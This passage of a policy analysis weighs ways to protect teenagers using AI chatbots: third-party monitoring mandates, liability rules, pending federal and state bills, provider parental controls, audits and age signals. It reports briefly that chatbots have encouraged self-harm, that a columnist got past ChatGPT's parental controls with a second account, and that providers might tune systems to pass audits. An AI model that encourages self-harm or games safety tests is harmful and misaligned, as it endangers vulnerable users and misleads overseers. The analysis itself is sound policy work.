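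A child is unlikely to sue a parent who ignored an alert. The parent's conduct is more likely to come up when the parent sues the provider, since most states let courts reduce damages by the claimant's share of the blame. OpenAI already blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT in its November 2025 answer in the Raine case. A provider could make a similar argument about an unread alert or a monitor that the family never installed.

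A fair division would make each party answer for the part it controls.

| What goes wrong | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|
| The chatbot encourages self-harm | The provider, whether or not a tool is connected |
| A message reaches the tool late or never | The provider, unless the tool's own systems were down |
| The tool receives the message and misses the danger | The toolmaker, if it was careless or broke a promise |
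| The tool blocks a reply that offered help | The toolmaker |
| The toolmaker leaks the conversation | The toolmaker |
| The parent ignores a correct alert | The parent, but the provider still answers for harmful replies |

Sammy's Law deals with one row of this table. Under the House bill, if a platform complied in good faith with the law and the FTC's guidance, only the FTC can win damages from it for transferring a child's data to a vendor. That is reasonable, because the law would force the platform to transfer the data. The bill gives vendors no such protection, but it also doesn't require them to carry insurance, so a family that won a case against a small vendor might collect nothing.

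The shield covers only harm "arising out of the transfer of user data", and the bill leaves state tort law in force, so a platform could still be sued over its own design. But in an AI version of the bill, a provider that saw a crisis and did nothing might use that phrase to argue that it had transferred the conversation and that the harm arose from what the vendor did next. Drafters could avoid this by limiting the shield to leaks and misuse by the vendor after a proper transfer.

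### Would providers do less?

A provider that has to open its chatbot to outside tools might put less effort into its own safeguards and tell families to install a tool instead. Most families wouldn't, judging by how few parents use the controls they already have, so even a slight weakening of the provider's safeguards could cause more harm than the tools prevent. If there were 100 serious incidents a year, spread evenly across families, and a fifth of families installed a tool that halved their risk, the total would fall to 90. If the provider then relaxed its own protections and incidents among the other families rose by an eighth, from 80 to 90, the total would return to 100.

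These numbers are invented, and there is no direct evidence that AI providers would behave this way. Providers would still have reputations to protect, and outside monitors might expose failures that are now hidden. Lawsuits also seem to make providers focus on safety. OpenAI announced its parental controls about a week after the Raines sued. The danger is greatest if a mandate weakens the pressure from lawsuits, for example because legislators give providers a broad exemption from liability in exchange for allowing access.

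A few clauses could prevent most of it. The law should say that offering an interface doesn't satisfy any of the provider's other duties, and that a family's failure to use a tool is no defence and can't reduce damages. The provider should have to keep its own self-harm safeguards and alerts running when a tool is connected, unless an adult user turns them off for their own account. The one exception in the provider's favour should be that it isn't liable for a reply the tool blocked.

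These rules would work only if a court could find out what happened. The provider should record when it sent each message to the tool, and the toolmaker should record when it received the message and whether it raised an alert. The records need times and outcomes but not the conversation, so both companies could keep them after the deadline for deleting the text. Without these records, a grieving family could face two companies that blame each other and have no way to show which one failed.

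## What else could achieve the same protection?

The parent of the 15-year-old wants to know quickly if a conversation with a chatbot turns dangerous, and wants someone other than the provider to decide what counts as dangerous. An access mandate could give the parent both. Most alternatives that legislators are considering would warn the parent but let the provider decide what counts as dangerous. Others would not warn the parent but might make a warning less necessary.

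### The provider's own controls

OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT won't work and turn off voice mode, image generation and the chatbot's memory of earlier chats. The parent can also stop OpenAI from training its models on the teenager's conversations. OpenAI can send parents self-harm alerts only if the accounts are linked.

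Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tried the controls soon after they came out. He got past them in minutes by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. When he staged a conversation about self-harm, the alert took about a day to arrive. This was one test of a new product, and OpenAI may have made its alerts faster since. The new account is a more lasting problem, because the controls apply to an account rather than to a child. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, so a teenager's second account may now get stricter content rules. But it still wouldn't be linked to the parent, so the parent would get no alerts from it.

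In November 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that reviews technology, and a Stanford psychiatry lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots mostly responded well to short, explicit statements about suicide. They did worse in longer, more realistic conversations, where signs of trouble appeared gradually. The testers advised teenagers not to use them for mental health support.

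These tests partly support a mandate, since a second company might send a faster alert. But an outside tool connected to the teenager's first account would miss a second account too, and guard models also struggle with long conversations.

### What Congress and the states would require

The *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act, would show parents more than any other bill in Congress. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it in April with three other senators. A child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account. If the provider knew a new user was a teenager, it would have to notify a parent, get their consent, and offer them a family account.

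A family account would let the parent limit the teenager's time, switch off notifications and purchases, and decide how long the chatbot may remember what the teenager wrote. The parent could also read "a full record of the conversations and activity", and the provider would have to supply features for analysing it.

This is more than the parent asked to read. The bill's original text required alerts only when a child tried to get around the controls, so it didn't require any warning about self-harm. The committee amended the bill and approved it by voice vote on 5 August. Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* that companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and notify their parents if they have a family account.

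The original CHATBOT Act gives outside tools no role, and Cruz doesn't mention one in his description of the amended version. But the bill comes close to an access mandate because it would make the provider assemble the whole conversation for someone other than the teenager. If it also let the parent choose a registered tool to receive that record as it grew, the provider would already have done much of the technical work.

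The bill covers almost the opposite set of services from Sammy's Law. It applies to services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, so it would cover ChatGPT but probably not Meta AI inside Instagram. It defines a user as someone who registers an account or creates a profile, which leaves out teenagers who use a chatbot without logging in.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants Congress to reject the bill. Writing for EFF in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects that Congress would impose "a single, highly invasive model" of supervision on families who disagree about how much independence teenagers should have. He thinks parents who want family accounts should be free to choose services that offer them. EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a letter to the committee,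 warns that a "permanent, centralized record" of teenagers' conversations would attract hackers, identity thieves and people bringing lawsuits.

The original bill doesn't require the record to be permanent, and chatbots already store many conversations until the user deletes them. But EFF is right that the bill sets no security rules for the record. The bill also doesn't specify whether a chat the teenager deletes must stay in the record. The argument about choice is weaker while the main chatbots give parents no independent monitor to choose. EFF would prefer a privacy law for people of all ages, along with enforcement of existing law. That could protect the teenager's conversations from misuse, but it wouldn't warn the parent of anything.

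The *Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids’ Informed Digital Safety Act*, or SAFE KIDS Act, would give teenagers more privacy. Parents would see which chatbots a child used and for how long, but the bill doesn't give them transcripts. If a provider determined that a child was at imminent risk of suicide, it would have to alert a linked parent "as soon as feasibly possible". The provider would also have to tell the child beforehand that such alerts exist.

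The provider could withhold an alert if there was a reasonable basis, "as determined by the Commission" (the FTC), to believe that the alert was not in the child's best interest. This could protect a teenager who is in danger at home. But the FTC can't rule on individual emergencies as they happen, so it would have to write general rules in advance.

The SAFE KIDS Act would give the parent much of what they want. Its age rules would also help with second accounts, because a provider would have to treat every user as a child until it verified that they were an adult. A provider that failed to maintain a required safeguard could owe $1,000 per violation for each user, so a single failure that affected 100,000 children could lead to a $100 million penalty. The provider couldn't use a parent's choice of settings as a general defence in court.

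But the provider alone would decide whether a risk was imminent, and the bill could make an outside opinion harder to get. It bars providers from transferring data from their crisis procedures to third parties, except as needed to send the alerts. A provider could cite that clause to refuse to give a vendor its risk score, and perhaps the conversation behind it. If Congress wanted both this bill and an access mandate, it would need to write an exception for tools the family had chosen.

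The KIDS Act, which the House passed in June, would require much less of chatbot providers. According to the Congressional Research Service, they would have to tell minors that a chatbot is not a person, offer a crisis hotline in response to prompts about suicide, and have reasonable policies on matters such as sexual exploitation. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the bill would also require parental controls for chatbots. But the sections of the chatbot title printed in the Congressional Record cover prohibited statements, disclosures and policies, and none is devoted to parental controls or outside tools. Parents would probably not be told if their teenager was shown a hotline number.

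Many child-safety groups want stronger duties on the companies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the American Counseling Association and the American Federation of Teachers among the bill's supporters. The National Center also organised a briefing against the House's KIDS Act where, according to Roll Call, law professor Mary Graw Leary argued that social media companies wanted to become an industry with no duty to design safe products. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right* (2026) praised the Senate committee's bills for requiring companies to build safer products.

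A mandate to allow third-party safety tools can't replace duties to design chatbots safely. A monitor might warn a parent after a chatbot has begun to encourage self-harm, but a chatbot designed not to encourage self-harm would protect every child who used it.

States have acted faster than Congress. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states by late August. By November, the Future of Privacy Forum, which publishes the tracker, had counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states during the year. California's SB 243, one of the earlier laws, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and to refer users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, the companies must also remind users they know are minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

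Gluck and Fryc sort these laws by 19 kinds of provision, including parental tools, harm detection and independent audits, but have no category for outside safety tools.

A state could still pass an access mandate. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that the act would override only conflicting state laws, and that a state law giving parents further controls might be enforceable. The CHATBOT Act as introduced and the SAFE KIDS Act would also allow stronger state protections for children.

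### Audits of the provider's safeguards

An independent audit can show whether a provider's alerts work, though it can't tell a parent that a particular teenager is in danger. Under the SAFE KIDS Act, an outside auditor would examine each provider every year, using test accounts instead of real children's chats. An auditor could pose as a 15-year-old for several weeks, act out a slow decline, and check whether the linked parent got an alert and how long it took. The auditor would also count the dangers the provider missed, which families can't do themselves.

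The public would see much less than the auditor. The FTC would receive the report in confidence, the provider would publish a redacted summary, and the FTC would add a short summary to a public registry. Researchers could apply for combined data, but only if they agreed not to identify the providers. A parent choosing between ChatGPT and Gemini needs to compare providers, so it would be better to publish each one's miss rate and average delay. Providers might then tune their systems to the test, but auditors could reduce this by changing the test conversations every year.

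The bill's funding rules also need fixing. The provider pays for the audit, but the auditor must not have received money from any chatbot provider in the past three years and may not receive any during the audit. Read literally, these rules mean an auditor could collect its fee only after the audit and would then be disqualified from further audits for three years. Paying auditors through the FTC would solve this.

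A yearly test can also go out of date quickly, because providers often change their models. The SAFE KIDS Act requires a new risk assessment before a materially different version reaches children, but the provider does that assessment itself.

### Controls in the phone and the app store

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, proposes that Congress require operating systems to offer a "trustworthy child flag" that identifies a user as a child (Ambrose, 2026, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*). A parent could switch it on when setting up the device, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block that content for children. Ambrose also supports parental controls and voluntary industry standards, but opposes bans for minors and age checks for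 everyone. Ambrose calls the CHATBOT Act flawed but praises it for letting parents adjust their children's settings.

California passed a related law in 2025. From January 2027, it is due to require operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and give apps the user's age bracket on request.

A signal like this would help with teenagers who are registered as adults, because the phone could identify the user as a child even if the teenager had entered a false date of birth in the app. But it carries no information about the conversation, so it can't warn the parent about self-harm, and it doesn't help when the teenager borrows a friend's laptop. It would be most useful alongside other measures. Under both an access mandate and the SAFE KIDS Act, providers need to know which accounts belong to children, and the Act already lets them use signals from an operating system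 or app store.

Apple and Google could also check chatbot conversations for signs of self-harm on the phone itself, as Apple already checks children's messages for nude pictures. This could work in any chatbot app, including small companion apps that have no safety team. But parents would depend on Apple's or Google's judgement instead of OpenAI's, and Google also makes a chatbot, Gemini.

### Voluntary interfaces and shared tools

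Providers could open an interface without a law requiring it. OpenAI and Anthropic could give families a smaller version of the compliance interfaces they already offer employers, probably within months. Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths give them some reason to do so, and the first provider to offer such an interface could advertise it to parents.

But a provider could later withdraw permission, as Twitter did with Block Party. A public commitment to keep the interface open for several years, with a long notice period, would make the offer more useful. Microsoft made a similar promise about Windows, though under pressure from a regulator. In the United States, the FTC could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, so even a voluntary commitment would have some legal force.

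Companies have been more willing to share safety software than to give third-party tools access. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that develops free safety software, launched in February 2025 with backing from OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. It later worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard. Roblox has also released Sentinel, a tool that looks for signs of child exploitation across many messages instead of checking each one separately.

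Free tools make it cheaper to recognise danger, which helps small companion apps most, but they don't give the parent's software access to the conversation. A mandate would make these tools more useful, because a new monitoring company could start with a free guard model and spend its money on security.

### A right to build without permission

A law could stop providers from punishing people who use outside safety tools, instead of requiring providers to cooperate with those tools. A browser extension can already read both sides of a ChatGPT conversation on a family's computer, and a recent court ruling has reduced the risk from hacking law for some such tools. Legislators could make terms of service unenforceable against a safety tool that a user or parent has installed, and bar the provider from closing an account because of it.

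This would cost providers very little, and existing tools would benefit as soon as the law took effect. Providers couldn't price the tools out of the market, since the tools wouldn't use their APIs. But a change to the ChatGPT page could suddenly break a tool without the parent noticing. The right would also do little for families with iPhones, because Apple's restrictions would remain.

A general right to use third-party safety tools would protect harmful tools as well as useful ones. Urban VPN's extensions, which copied users' AI conversations, worked much as a useful monitor would. The law should therefore protect only tools that meet certain conditions, such as passing a security check and using the data only for safety. Legislators would also have to decide whether providers could deliberately block these tools. If the law prohibited this, courts might have to judge whether a provider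 had redesigned its product in order to block a tool, and providers might find it easier to offer an official interface.

### Keeping minors out

Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, as introduced in 2025, would ban under-18s from AI companions (chatbots designed to simulate friendship or emotional interaction) and require age verification for chatbots generally. Committee members have since amended it. According to Roll Call, providers could check government identification or use "any other commercially reasonable method". One Senate Judiciary Committee amendment would accept age information held by an operating system or app store if it came from verified identification. The bill seems to have strong support. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* reported that a committee voted 22–0 for a Senate bill restricting children's use of chatbots, probably this one.

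EFF opposes the GUARD Act too. In *The GUARD Act Isn’t Targeting Dangerous AI*, Mullin (2026) argues that the act would push companies to block minors from a wide range of products, and that adults would also have to prove their age.

A ban that worked would remove the need for a monitor on the chatbots it covered. But a ban can send teenagers to smaller apps with fewer safeguards, as Character.AI's did. A 15-year-old who gets past a ban also looks like an adult to the provider, so neither the provider's parental alerts nor a parent's chosen tool would work on that account.

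### How the options compare

| Option | Who must act | What outsiders can see | Speed | Main weakness | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access mandate | Providers, toolmakers and a regulator | Both sides of the conversation, if the family agrees | Probably a year or more after a law passes | Helps only families that choose a tool | No known law for chatbots |
| Provider's own controls | Providers | Nothing; parents get alerts or transcripts | Some exist now | The provider judges its own product | Some state duties in force; federal bills pending |
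| Phone and app-store controls | Apple, Google and app makers | An age signal | Some exist now | An age signal can't warn of danger | California law due in January 2027 |
| Voluntary interfaces and shared tools | Providers and developers | Whatever the provider allows | Possibly months | The provider can withdraw access | Allowed, but not required |
| Right to build without permission | Legislators, then toolmakers | Both sides in a browser, less on a phone | Immediate for existing tools | Tools can break without warning | Partly unsettled in the courts |
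| Independent audits | Providers and auditors | Test conversations, not real ones | Yearly | No warning about a particular child | Proposed in the SAFE KIDS Act |
| Age limits or bans | Providers | Age data, if an outside company checks ages | Some exist now | Teenagers can pass as adults or go elsewhere | GUARD Act pending in the Senate |

Provider controls, age signals and audits would combine well with a mandate. An auditor's test accounts could check whether the provider's interface delivers messages on time and whether the outside tool catches the danger in them. A voluntary interface that met the mandate's standard could count towards compliance, which would reward companies that opened up early. A right to build tools without permission would be a fallback for families using apps too small for the mandate to cover. Bans fit least well, because a parent can't connect a tool to an account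 the child isn't supposed to have.

A fast provider alert, backed by published audits, is the alternative most likely to make a mandate unnecessary for the parent in this case. If audits showed that ChatGPT detected nearly all the staged crises and alerted parents within minutes, a second monitor would add little for most families, and no other company would need to hold the teenager's conversations. An outside tool would still help families that wanted a lower threshold for alerts after a suicide attempt, or the same monitor across several chatbots. It would also help adults who want to filter their own chats, because bills aimed at minors do little for them. If the audits found long delays or many missed crises, legislators would have much better evidence for a mandate than they have now.
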